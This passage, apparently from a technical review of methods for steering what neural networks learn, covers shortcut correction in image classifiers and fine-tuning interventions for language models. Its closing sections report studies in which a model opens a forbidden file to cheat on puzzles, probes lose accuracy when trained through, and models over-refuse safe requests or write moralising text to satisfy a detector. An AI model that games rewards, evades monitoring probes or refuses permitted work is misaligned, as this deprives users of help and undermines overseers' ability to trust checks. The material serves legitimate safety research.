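| Average | 64.7 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 84.1 |

RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on eight of the nine data sets, which supports Dreyer and colleagues' ranking. But P-ClArC beat the uncorrected network on all nine, while RR-ClArC did slightly worse than the uncorrected network on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Neither method helped much on Blond, where the shortcut is a mixture of many visible traits that a single direction may not capture.

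CFKD led the comparison, but it received information that the other methods lacked. It needs an expert to judge the altered images, and Delzer and Bender replaced the expert with a network trained on data without the shortcut. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The design also put DFR at a disadvantage, because DFR had to reuse images that the network had already memorised.

In practice, nobody may have labelled which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated some tests with labels obtained by grouping similar heatmaps. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. On the symmetric Squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, even though the new labels were almost identical to the correct ones. These swings are mostly due to luck in choosing settings. RR-ClArC requires choosing a layer, a direction, a form of penalty and a value of λ, which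 ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Two validation images per rare group are too few to reliably identify the best combination.

Using validation images to choose between the two kinds of direction can lower the test score. Covariance directions usually worked better than those from a linear classifier, but for P-ClArC on Follicles, a classifier direction did better on the validation images. It then scored 76.6% on the test images, whereas a covariance direction with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%.

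## Steering through altered training inputs

The methods described so far mostly steer a network through a measure of relevance, such as a gradient, a heatmap or a concept direction. Developers can also steer a network without such a measure, by changing the training inputs and specifying what the network should output for each changed input. Heo and colleagues discouraged features this way by altering the marked inputs and requiring the prediction to stay correct. Changed inputs can also encourage features.

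### Training on the evidence alone

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, trained models to answer questions about pictures. For each question, annotations marked the objects that mattered. Two of the losses use pictures with some objects blanked out:

sufficiency loss = −log p(y | marked objects only)

uncertainty loss = (1/K) · Σk log [ (1/K) / p(k | unmarked objects only) ]

Here y is the right answer, K is the number of possible answers, and p is the model's probability. The sufficiency loss is low when the model predicts the right answer from the marked objects alone. The uncertainty loss is zero when the model, given only the other objects, assigns every answer the same probability.

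For example, suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its log-odds for the right class are a + c. The bird contributes a and the background contributes c, and blanking out either one sets its contribution to zero. In training, every bird appears against its usual background. The losses for different contributions are:

| Bird a, background c | Ordinary loss | Sufficiency loss | Uncertainty loss |
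|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 2, 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 4, 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4, 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.33 |

The ordinary loss is the same for the first three rows, while the sufficiency loss favours relying on the bird. Unlike a direct reward for relevance, the sufficiency loss has a lower bound, and because it uses the label, it also teaches the network which way the bird should push the prediction. But it does not discourage relying on the background. In the last row the sufficiency loss is low, yet a waterbird on land would get log-odds of 4 − 4 = 0, or a probability of 50%, a problem that only the uncertainty loss detects.

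Ying and colleagues tested the losses on computer-generated scenes, with a shifted test that contained a different mix of question types. All figures are in per cent, and the last column is the model's average confidence in its answer:

| Training | Accuracy, shifted test | Accuracy, marked objects only | Confidence, unmarked objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 76.9 | 81.4 |
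| Sufficiency with random objects | 39.1 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Full method | 43.8 | 76.7 | 43.6 |

The full method combines both losses with two others that act on attributions. With random annotations, its accuracy on the shifted test was only 33.3%, so the real annotations did contribute. But for the sufficiency loss alone, random objects produced more than half of the gain, which suggests that training on incomplete images is useful in itself.

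Each loss also had a side effect. The sufficiency loss made the model more confident when the relevant objects were missing, and the uncertainty loss made it almost useless when only the relevant objects remained. This is probably because the models partly learned a general response to blanked-out objects, regardless of which objects they were. Using both losses limits this, because the model then has to respond differently depending on which objects are blanked out.

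### Replacing the object or the background

When part of an image is removed, filling the gap with realistic content makes the change less conspicuous. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) used two kinds of altered photograph. One keeps the object and its label but changes the background. The other removes the object and fills the hole to match its surroundings. For this second kind, the loss is −log(1 − p(y)), which is low when the network assigns a low probability to the object's class. They removed a whole rectangle around the object because the outline of an object-shaped hole can reveal what was there.

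They also tried the uncertainty loss for images without the object, but it worked poorly. The loss they used instead is not lowest when the background has no influence. In the bird example, it keeps falling as c drops below zero, so a network could learn to treat water as evidence against waterbirds. This pressure is weaker with many classes, because assigning equal probability to nine classes already gives a loss of only 0.12.

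The test used photographs in nine classes. In the shifted version, each object appeared on a background from another class. The last column shows how much the new background raised the probability of its own class, in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, shifted test | Effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.5 | 48.5 | 9.9 |
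| Object removed | 80.5 | 50.0 | 7.4 |
| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 | 9.2 |
| All three | 81.9 | 55.5 | 6.8 |

Shuffling the background improved accuracy more than removing the object did, but reduced reliance on the background less. Much of its benefit probably came from the network learning the objects better, since it also improved accuracy on the original photographs. The effect of removing the object also depended on what replaced it. When Chang and colleagues covered the object with tiles cut from the background, accuracy on the shifted test fell to 45.9%, lower than with ordinary training.

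Replacing backgrounds is most useful when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed all 240 birds in unusual habitats from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 33.4% with ordinary training and 27.6% with group DRO, which had no rare groups left to upweight. Chang and colleagues' method reached 79.1% using an exact outline of every bird. Roder and Schweighofer's method scored 13.1 points higher with annotations on only 287 images. They trained a small network on those images to find the birds in all the others, then pasted each bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

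Masks, like attribution penalties, cannot isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image. If every photograph of a waterbird has a blue tint, the bird is still tinted after it is cut out. In the 2026 comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues, training on the object alone did best against patches and strongly misleading backgrounds but was weaker against a colour cast over the whole image.

Masking backgrounds can also fail. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) describes models trained to recognise individual animals with the background removed from 25%, 50% or 75% of the images. This generally weakened the models' reliance on shortcuts, but on a set of aerial cattle photographs that reliance remained strong at all three percentages. On some other sets, the models relied less on shortcuts but still did not become good at recognising the animals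 themselves.

### Showing the preferred features first

A tint can be removed by converting the image to grey, but a network trained only on grey images may do badly on coloured ones. Arar, Fish and colleagues (2020), in *Focus-and-Expand*, therefore start training with only the preferred features and add the others gradually. A parameter α rises from 0 to 1 during training and controls the change in one of two ways:

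- **Mixing** picks the full version of each image with probability α and the reduced version otherwise.
- **Blending** combines the two versions of each image, pixel by pixel: xα = (1 − α)·x_reduced + α·x_full.

Both can also use a curve in place of α itself, so that the change is slower at first and faster later.

The model with two copies of the same information shows why the order can matter. If x1 is zero at first, training from weights (0, 0) ends at (0, 1). When x1 returns, the predictions are already perfect, so no error moves the weights and the model still relies on x2. In this model, x1 could return suddenly or gradually with the same result. Arar and colleagues argue that a sudden return works less well in deep networks, because unfamiliar features cause large errors that may move the weights away from the solution already found.

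They tested this on handwritten digits in which each digit has its own typical colour in training but not in the test. The less the colours vary around the typical one, the stronger the shortcut. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Training | Colours vary least | Colours vary most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.4 | 85.3 |
| Grey images, tested on grey images | 82.0 | 96.5 |
| Mixing | 85.2 | 96.8 |
| Blending | 86.4 | 97.0 |

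The grey networks are not an upper limit, because their accuracy also depends on how much the colours vary. This suggests that a digit's brightness still reveals its colour after conversion to grey.

Accuracy was 76.7% when the digits switched suddenly from grey to colour after 25 of 100 passes through the data and 62.8% when they switched after 75, compared with about 87% for the gradual versions. However, the paper's appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher for Focus-and-Expand than for the other experiments on these digits, so the gradual change may not explain the whole gap. In a second test, networks had to identify which keys a pair of hands was pressing. Accuracy was 79.1% when the background appeared gradually, 74.6% when it appeared suddenly and 75.0% when it was there from the start.

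The results are harder to interpret for a set of banana plants, where the task was to recognise which of four fertiliser treatments a plant had received. Each figure is the best of three runs:

| Training | Accuracy with background | Accuracy without background |
|---|---|---|
| With background | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| Without background | 33.0 | 65.4 |
| Blending | 62.2 | 48.9 |
| Mixing | 64.6 | 54.1 |

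Focus-and-Expand gave the best accuracy on complete photographs. But removing the background lowered the steered networks' accuracy by 10 to 13 points and the ordinary network's by only half a point. By this measure, the steered networks relied on the background more. Arar and colleagues instead point to Grad-CAM heatmaps, which look better focused on the plants. The unusual blank background could also have caused the drop, though it barely affected the ordinary network.

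The method has no term that keeps the network focused on the preferred features once α reaches 1, so later training can undo the steering. Arar and colleagues expect it to fail if the preferred features are much weaker than the rest, as when a network has to identify a face from the nose alone. The method also adds nothing if the network would learn to use those features in ordinary training.

### A teacher trained on clean images

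Masking and Focus-and-Expand both require a version of each image without the shortcut. Such a version may be impossible to make if the shortcut is, for instance, faint noise from a particular scanner. A small set of clean images can serve instead.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, first train a teacher network on clean images. They then train a student on the remaining, biased images, and require its hidden layers to support the same predictions as the teacher's. To obtain a prediction from a hidden layer, they attach a probe, a small linear classifier that reads the layer's activations. The student's loss is:

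L + Σi KL(pi, qi)

L is the ordinary prediction loss, pi and qi are the student's and teacher's predictions from layer i, and KL measures how much they differ. The sum also includes the final outputs. After each pass through the data, Boland and colleagues freeze the student and retrain its probes to fit its updated layers.

Hidden layers are used because different shortcuts affect different depths. In networks trained with noise as a shortcut, even the earliest layers gave overconfident predictions. When the shortcut was a small square, the overconfidence appeared mainly in later layers.

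The main tests used 2,914 chest X-rays, to detect a collapsed lung, and 1,120 images of skin lesions. The teacher received 20% of the images without any shortcut. In the student's images, an artificial shortcut revealed the label every time. The table gives AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, on test images where the shortcut was unrelated to the label:

| Images and shortcut | Ordinary | With teacher | Trained on clean data |
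|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| X-rays, square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| X-rays, square in a random place | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.752 |
| Skin, noise | 0.521 | 0.775 | 0.749 |
| Skin, square in a fixed place | 0.600 | 0.777 | 0.809 |
| Skin, square in a random place | 0.612 | 0.805 | 0.808 |

The student came close to a network trained on clean data, and sometimes exceeded it. Matching only the final outputs gave scores between 0.606 and 0.713, so matching the hidden layers contributed a lot, although matching five of the 17 was enough. A teacher trained on everyday photographs helped less than one trained on the medical task. The comparisons leave out the teacher, so it is unclear whether the student learned anything useful from the biased images that the teacher had not already learned from the clean ones.

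The method is less effective against some shortcuts. When the shortcut was noise in the X-rays, the student still detected the disease 38 percentage points more often if the shortcut agreed with the label than if it did not. The gap was 100 points with ordinary training and 13 points for the network trained on clean data. On synthetic brain scans, where the shortcut was a slight change in the brain's shape, the teacher reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

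Training the teacher on as few as 56 clean skin images substantially reduced the bias. Images from another hospital also worked, though the teacher needed more of them. Some of the teacher's images can contain the shortcut if it is hard to learn. When 15% of the teacher's images of diseased patients contained the randomly placed square, the student did about as well as before. Noise and the fixed square did noticeable harm at only 5%. Developers should therefore remove the most obvious shortcuts from the teacher's images first.

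### Prescribing the shape of an effect

Experts sometimes know how an input in tabular data should affect the outcome. For example, an engineer may know that concrete gains strength quickly at first and more slowly later. In *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) build such knowledge into training.

Partial dependence is a model's average output when some inputs are fixed at chosen values and the others vary as they do in the data:

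PD(h, v) = (1/N) · Σi h(v, zi)

Here h is the network, v is the fixed value, and zi contains the other inputs of example i. For example, the partial dependence of concrete strength at an age of 28 days is the average predicted strength when every sample's age is set to 28. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve.

The loss compares this curve with a function g of the shape that the expert expects:

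(1 − λ) · (1/N) · Σi (h(xi) − yi)² + λ · (1/M) · Σj (PD(h, vj) − g(vj))²

The first part is the ordinary error on N examples, and the second is the distance between the two curves at M chosen points. The steering weight λ lies between 0 and 1. For concrete, g(age) = φ0·ln(age) + φ1, where the expert supplies the logarithm and training finds the constants φ0 and φ1:

1. Fit g directly to the labels, ignoring the other inputs.
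2. Train the network for 50 passes with the combined loss, keeping g fixed.
3. Adjust the constants of g to bring it closer to the network's current partial dependence, then return to step 2.

In the example with two copies, the partial dependence on x2 is w2·x2, because x1 averages to zero. Prescribing g(x2) = 0.75·x2 therefore gives w2 a target of 0.75. The expert can state this target as an effect on the outcome, including its direction, instead of choosing an attribution.

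The M points can come from the training data or from an evenly spaced grid. A grid can cover values that never occur in training, because the second part of the loss needs no labels.

The main test was the Friedman problem, a standard artificial data set:

y = 10·sin(π·x0·x1) + 20·(x2 − 0.5)² + 10·x3 + 5·x4 + noise

Five further inputs have no effect. Claes and colleagues gave the network the form of the sine term and trained it on 300, 150 or 50 examples. Steering reduced the prediction error at every size, and a grid with the exact constants reduced it most. With 50 examples, a grid with estimated constants beat exact constants applied only at the training points. Prescribing the effects of x3 and x4 made little difference, since an unsteered network learned those linear effects anyway.

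Claes and colleagues then removed every example with x0 above 0.75 from training. All networks did worse in the missing region, but steering made the decline smaller, especially with a grid. The estimated constants can be a weak point. When the researchers instead prescribed the curve for x2, removed values above 0.75 and trained on 50 examples, networks with estimated constants did not recover the curve in the missing region.

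Two sets of real data gave similar results. One contains 1,030 concrete samples, and the other relates the acidity of inland waters to their alkalinity, for which the researchers also prescribed a logarithm. With 25 to 100 training examples, steering reduced the error, most clearly for the smallest sets. Steering mattered more when the test data lay outside the training range. Networks trained only on concrete up to 15 days old did almost as well on older concrete as networks trained on all ages, but only if the constraint used a grid. Without a grid, steering gave no consistent benefit in this test.

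A prior with the wrong form sometimes worked almost as well as the correct one. When Claes and colleagues prescribed a square root for concrete instead of a logarithm, steering no longer helped within the training range, but beyond it the grid was nearly as good as with the logarithm. On the Friedman problem, a sum of waves that could only approximate the true sine worked about as well as the correct form. Both wrong priors resembled the truth, though, and the experiments did not include one that got the direction of an effect wrong.

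The method also takes a lot of computation. A curve with 256 points and 300 examples requires 76,800 predictions, although a random subset of the examples gives an estimate with fewer. Models that add the known formula to a network's output did better than this method on the Friedman problem, because the true function is a sum, but worse on a problem where the known effect was multiplied by another.

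The most serious weakness is that opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose a treatment x helps half of patients and harms the other half, so that the outcome is x·z with z equal to 1 or −1. The partial dependence on x is then zero at every dose, so a network that ignores the treatment and one that relies on it heavily would both match a flat curve perfectly. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining the curve for each example instead, but have not tested this.

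Networks built to be monotone avoid this problem differently. If all the weights on the path from an input to the output are positive or zero, and every unit's output rises with its input, raising that input cannot lower the prediction. This holds for every patient and every dose, including doses outside the training data, whereas partial dependence steering controls only the average. But monotonicity fixes only the direction of an effect. A network that does not use the input is also monotone, so the constraint cannot by itself make a network rely on a feature.

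## Steering what language models learn in fine-tuning

Prescribing the shape of an effect requires an input that represents the feature. A language model has no such input for a trait like flattery or a tendency to invent facts. Its inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it learns to predict the next one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set to give it particular skills and manners. The features they want to steer are directions in its hidden activations, like the concept directions in image models. Unlike a pixel or a column in a table, these directions can move during training.

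A single text also teaches a model many things at once. Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire, which develops and sells tools for interpreting neural networks, wants developers to be able to keep the maths and reject the pirate speech, an aim it calls intentional design.

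The essay splits the gradient from the pirate text into labelled parts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, and another model can label them. The score of direction i is:

score_i = average over tokens of ai · (g · di)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, di is the direction, and ai is how active that direction is in the text. The high-scoring features included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So".

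These scores do not divide the gradient exactly, because the directions overlap. Suppose the maths direction is (1, 0), the pirate direction is (0.6, 0.8), and both have an activity of 1. A gradient of (1, 0) lies entirely along the maths direction, but the pirate direction still scores 0.6. Goodfire describes the method as somewhat hacky and says the field needs better ways to interpret gradients.

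### Why deleting a direction can fail

The obvious way to reject the pirate speech is to delete its direction v, which has length 1, from each gradient:

g′ = g − (g · v) · v

Goodfire argues that this fails because training on the texts still rewards the model for predicting pirate words, so the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. The essay gives no measurements to support this claim.

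A small model shows how a network could relearn an unwanted feature after a projection blocks it. The label is m + p, where m and p are independent features with variance 1, and p is unwanted. The hidden layer has two units, h1 = p and h2 = m, and the output is their sum. When a projection blocks h1, the output is m, so the error is −p. Because the error depends on p, gradient descent adds p to h2. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, h2 is m + 0.1p after one step. Training continues until the output contains all of p again, even though the projection still blocks h1.

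Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prove this more generally for two-layer linear networks in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. The new representation grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the unwanted feature and the remaining error. If the network can predict the labels without the feature, this correlation is zero and the representation does not grow. The argument is therefore strongest when the network cannot predict the training data without the unwanted feature, as with pirate speech.

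They also observed the effect in image networks. On a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird, they penalised reliance on a fixed background direction, and the network began to represent the background along a different one. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. In another test, they applied a method called LEACE to a middle layer so that linear classifiers could barely detect the background there. A nonlinear classifier still detected it with an AUC above 0.98, and linear classifiers could detect it again within two layers.

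Evidence from language models is more limited. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier failures. In one, a penalty on changes along a trait's direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions. In the other, training bypassed a penalty on features linked to misbehaviour within two passes through the data.

But a penalty on a fixed direction can also work. Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in the language model OLMo-3-7B. The model becomes sycophantic during direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. A language model judge flagged signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the answers, and more often in the rejected ones. Even removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. The preferred answers came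 mostly from a model that is far more sycophantic than the source of the rejected ones, which may be how OLMo picks up the trait without it being visible in individual answers.

They added this penalty to the loss:

λ · ((∇s · v) · (z · v))²

Here z is the activation, v is the sycophancy direction, and s measures how strongly the model prefers the chosen answer. The penalty kept sycophancy near its level before preference training while preserving most of the gains on six benchmarks. It worked with v either fixed or recomputed, and on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with λ between 0.1 and 1. Other forms of the penalty, such as one that adds noise along v, did not work.

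Models therefore do not always learn a behavior another way during training. This may be because the model could learn the preferences almost as well without sycophancy, so little error remained to train a new representation.

### Preventative steering

In preventative steering, developers add an unwanted trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it after training. This lets the model fit text that shows the trait without changing its weights to do so.

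Suppose a model's level of a trait is b + s, where b comes from the weights and s is the amount the developers add during training. The training texts have a level of 1, and the loss is (b + s − 1)². If b starts at 0, ordinary training with s = 0 raises it to 1. With s = 1, the loss is zero from the start, so b stays at 0 and the model does not show the trait once the developers remove s. If b starts at 1, training with s = 1 lowers it to 0, so the method can also reduce a trait the model already has.

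Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how it works:

1. Have a language model answer questions that invite the trait, once with instructions to show it and once with instructions to avoid it.
2. Run the model that is to be fine-tuned on both sets of answers, and subtract the average activation for the second set from that for the first. The difference is the persona vector v.
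3. During fine-tuning, replace the activation h at one layer with h + εv, where ε sets the strength.
4. Remove εv when training ends.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that gave malicious advice. Another model scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. On the most extreme data, the score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 with preventative steering. On milder data, preventative steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left 98% of the trait in place, and adding the sycophancy vector left 95%.

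They also tested whether preventative steering could remove an existing trait. They trained a model on the most extreme data, then trained it again on the same data. Preventative steering in the second round lowered the score by 61 points compared with ordinary training. Inoculation prompting adds prompts during training that ask for the trait, and omits them afterwards. It protected new models about as well, but lowered the already trained model's score by only 0.7 points.

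Preventative steering can keep a model from learning harmless behavior in the same training data. When the malicious answers were also written entirely in capital letters, ordinary training taught the model to write 99.4% of its text in capitals. Preventative steering at the strength used above cut this to 50.8%. Stronger steering blocked almost all of the malice but also prevented the model from learning to use capitals.

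Measurements of the gradient partly support the simple explanation above. Without steering, the gradient pushed activations towards the trait, and adding the vector reversed the push. But when Grant and colleagues deleted this part of the gradient, preventative steering still gave some protection, so the reversal does not fully explain the protection.

Preventative steering can also preserve useful learning. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent facts. Preventative steering returned this tendency to its original level, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the hallucination vector while the fine-tuned model generated text reduced invention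 just as much, but lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37%.

The method was less successful in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* by Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations and measured how often harmful requests from a standard test succeeded. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | Hallucination left at the strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeed, no steering | Harmful requests that succeed, strongest steering |
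|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Steering changed how the models handled harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination. The models mostly handled these requests better, probably because steering counteracted the fine-tuning data, which had weakened their refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while another test showed a slight improvement. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed, so they would not have revealed any of these effects.

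Differences between the two studies could explain the weaker suppression. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts, while Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on answers that displayed the trait. Each result from Tang and colleagues also comes from a single training run.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour, but only in a part of the network that developers can later remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the general technique, in which developers choose which parts of the network each example may update. They multiply the gradient flowing to each part by a factor, where 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. The factors affect only the gradient, so they don't directly change the network's predictions.

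*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the technique to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The model has two adapters, "retain" and "forget", which are small sets of extra weights. When a detector flags an example of unwanted behaviour, the retain adapter receives no update and the forget adapter receives a doubled one, which keeps the total update the same size as in ordinary training.

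A model's level of pirate speech can be modeled as r + f, where r comes from the retain adapter and f from the forget adapter. Both start at 0, and the training texts have a level of 1. If the detector flags every pirate text, only f changes, rising to 1, and removing the forget adapter removes all the pirate speech. If the detector flags only half of the texts and the others update both adapters equally, training ends with r = 0.25 and f = 0.75. Removing the forget adapter then removes three quarters of the pirate speech, compared with half after training without routing.

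Gradient routing tolerates detector misses better than deleting the flagged texts does, because learning in the forget adapter also reduces the error on texts that the detector misses. If developers deleted only half of the pirate texts, the other half would still teach the model to talk like a pirate. But gradient routing still needs a detector, and it routes whole examples, so what the model learns about maths from a flagged pirate text would also go to the forget adapter unless developers routed individual tokens.

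### Learning a feature from gradients

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025), by contrast, edits a model after training. It uses gradients to learn which weights to change, then changes them in a single step. Drechsel and Herbold presented the method at ICLR 2026.

For gender, the method takes sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights twice, once with "she" as the right answer (g₊) and once with "he" (g₋). Subtracting one gradient from the other removes most of what they have in common and leaves the part related to gender.

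A small network then learns to predict this difference from g₊ alone. It compresses the gradient into a single number h between −1 and 1, and expands h into a change for every weight:

h = tanh(we · g₊ + be)

change(h) = h · wd + bd

After training, h is usually near one end of its range for female examples, near the other end for male examples, and closer to 0 for unrelated words. The edited model has the weights W + α · change(h). Developers can choose h and α to make the model favour female pronouns, favour male ones, or treat them more equally. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of the two for each model and selected one that balanced the pronouns while preserving the model's general language ability.

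They compared methods on seven language models using two measures of bias, and converted each method's rank into a score between 0 and 1. For gender, the unedited models scored 0.17 and GRADIEND scored 0.46, narrowly the best of the methods that change weights. Combining GRADIEND with a method that removes gender information from the activations as the model runs gave the highest score, 0.88. GRADIEND was less successful for race and religion, where the training sentences were noisier and each edit dealt with only two groups. It also sometimes damaged general language ability.

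A later study, *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* by Drechsel and Herbold (2026), compared ways of detecting and changing features across 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions computed from activations were best at detecting features, while those computed from gradients were best at changing the models' predictions. A simple average of gradient differences changed predictions more than GRADIEND's small network did.

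A direction that detects a trait well may therefore be a poor choice for steering, as with the concept directions in image networks.

### Rewarding good corrections

Some features are difficult to steer because checking the behaviour takes a lot of work. To find out whether a model has invented a fact, someone has to look it up. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire researchers Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace most of these checks with probes that read a model's activations.

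They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false and judged attempts to correct them. The probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. The full system has four steps:

1. A probe finds each passage that makes a checkable claim.
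2. Another probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. If it is probably false, the model receives a separate prompt asking whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.

In training, the reward is the score from step 4 multiplied by two scores from the original Gemma, one for clarity and one for staying on topic. The probes in step 4 run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training has to write text that leads to high scores when the frozen copy reads it. It cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations.

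After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This includes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer improve the text that follows | 35 |
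| Corrections fix the false claims themselves | 13 |

Only the first part would remain if someone used the trained model on its own, since the other two require the probes to keep running and the model to keep writing corrections. When the corrections were not inserted into the answer, the system reduced hallucinations by only 31%, because the later text could not benefit from them.

The original model achieved about the same reduction as this without reinforcement learning, when it used the probes and inserted its own corrections. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web summary of the study, reports that the improvement in later text accounted for 24.9 points of that reduction. Roughly half of the 58% could therefore be achieved without training. But training did improve the corrections, and the share of successful ones was still rising slightly when training ended.

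In use, the probes detected only 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were actually false. The model corrected 22% of the detected claims and properly retracted another 36%, so it directly corrected or retracted about a third of all the false claims.

The researchers checked whether the trained model had learned a shortcut for avoiding errors. It still made about 63 claims per answer, so it had not become vaguer. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard tests stayed within about a point, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Because Gemini both labelled the training data and evaluated the trained model, the model could have learned to score well with Gemini without making its answers more accurate. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

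The main practical advantage is lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

### Does training on a probe spoil it?

Researchers can also use interpretability tools to check models after training. A probe for deception could detect signs of it in a model's activations even when the model's answers look honest. Critics argue that training on such a probe destroys its value as an independent check, because optimisation reinforces any change that improves the score, including one that hides deception from the probe.

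Suppose a probe scores the activations a along a direction v by computing v · a, and training penalises a high score. Gradient descent can lower the score by making the model behave better or by moving the activations away from v without changing the model's behaviour, and nothing in the penalty favours the better behaviour. Critics also doubt that choosing among labelled parts of a gradient solves the problem, because the unwanted learning can move into parts that nobody has labelled correctly.

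Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this training make the probe unreliable, but argues that better designs avoid this. In the hallucination study, the reward probes ranked corrections about equally well whether they ran on the original model or on the trained one. The company suggests checking the trained model with different tools from those used in training. Training needs methods that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a final check could use slow, thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model. Goodfire acknowledges that these solutions are still hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together.

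Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and the exact target was in a file the model was not allowed to open. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a cheating detector's score from the reward almost eliminated the cheating, and the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly.

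Every version of the detector changed the behaviour, but their effects on the original probe differed. When gradients could flow through the probe's score into the model's activations, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where 50% is chance. When the score only changed the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. In both cases, a new linear probe trained on the finished model detected cheating 97% to 98% of the time.

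A second experiment trained models not to give harmful answers. When gradients flowed through the probe, its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates, it was 0.30 in one model, so the probe usually rated safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. When the same probe was used as a reward, its AUC was still at least 0.84 after 50 updates.

These results support Goodfire's claim that the design matters, but they don't settle the dispute. A new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Developers can easily collect examples of a model opening a forbidden file, but they may have none of a kind of deception they did not anticipate. Most of the favourable evidence comes from a company with a commercial interest in these methods, and the harmfulness experiment used one training run per setting. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might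 eventually defeat their frozen probes.

Training can still optimise the text for a better score when the copy is frozen. In the harmfulness experiment, a reward from a frozen copy reduced harmful answers almost to zero, but the models then refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, they began to write long moralising passages or repeat refusals, which the detector rated as harmless. The original probe can therefore remain accurate while training produces answers that get a low score but are not good.

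### Building readable concepts in

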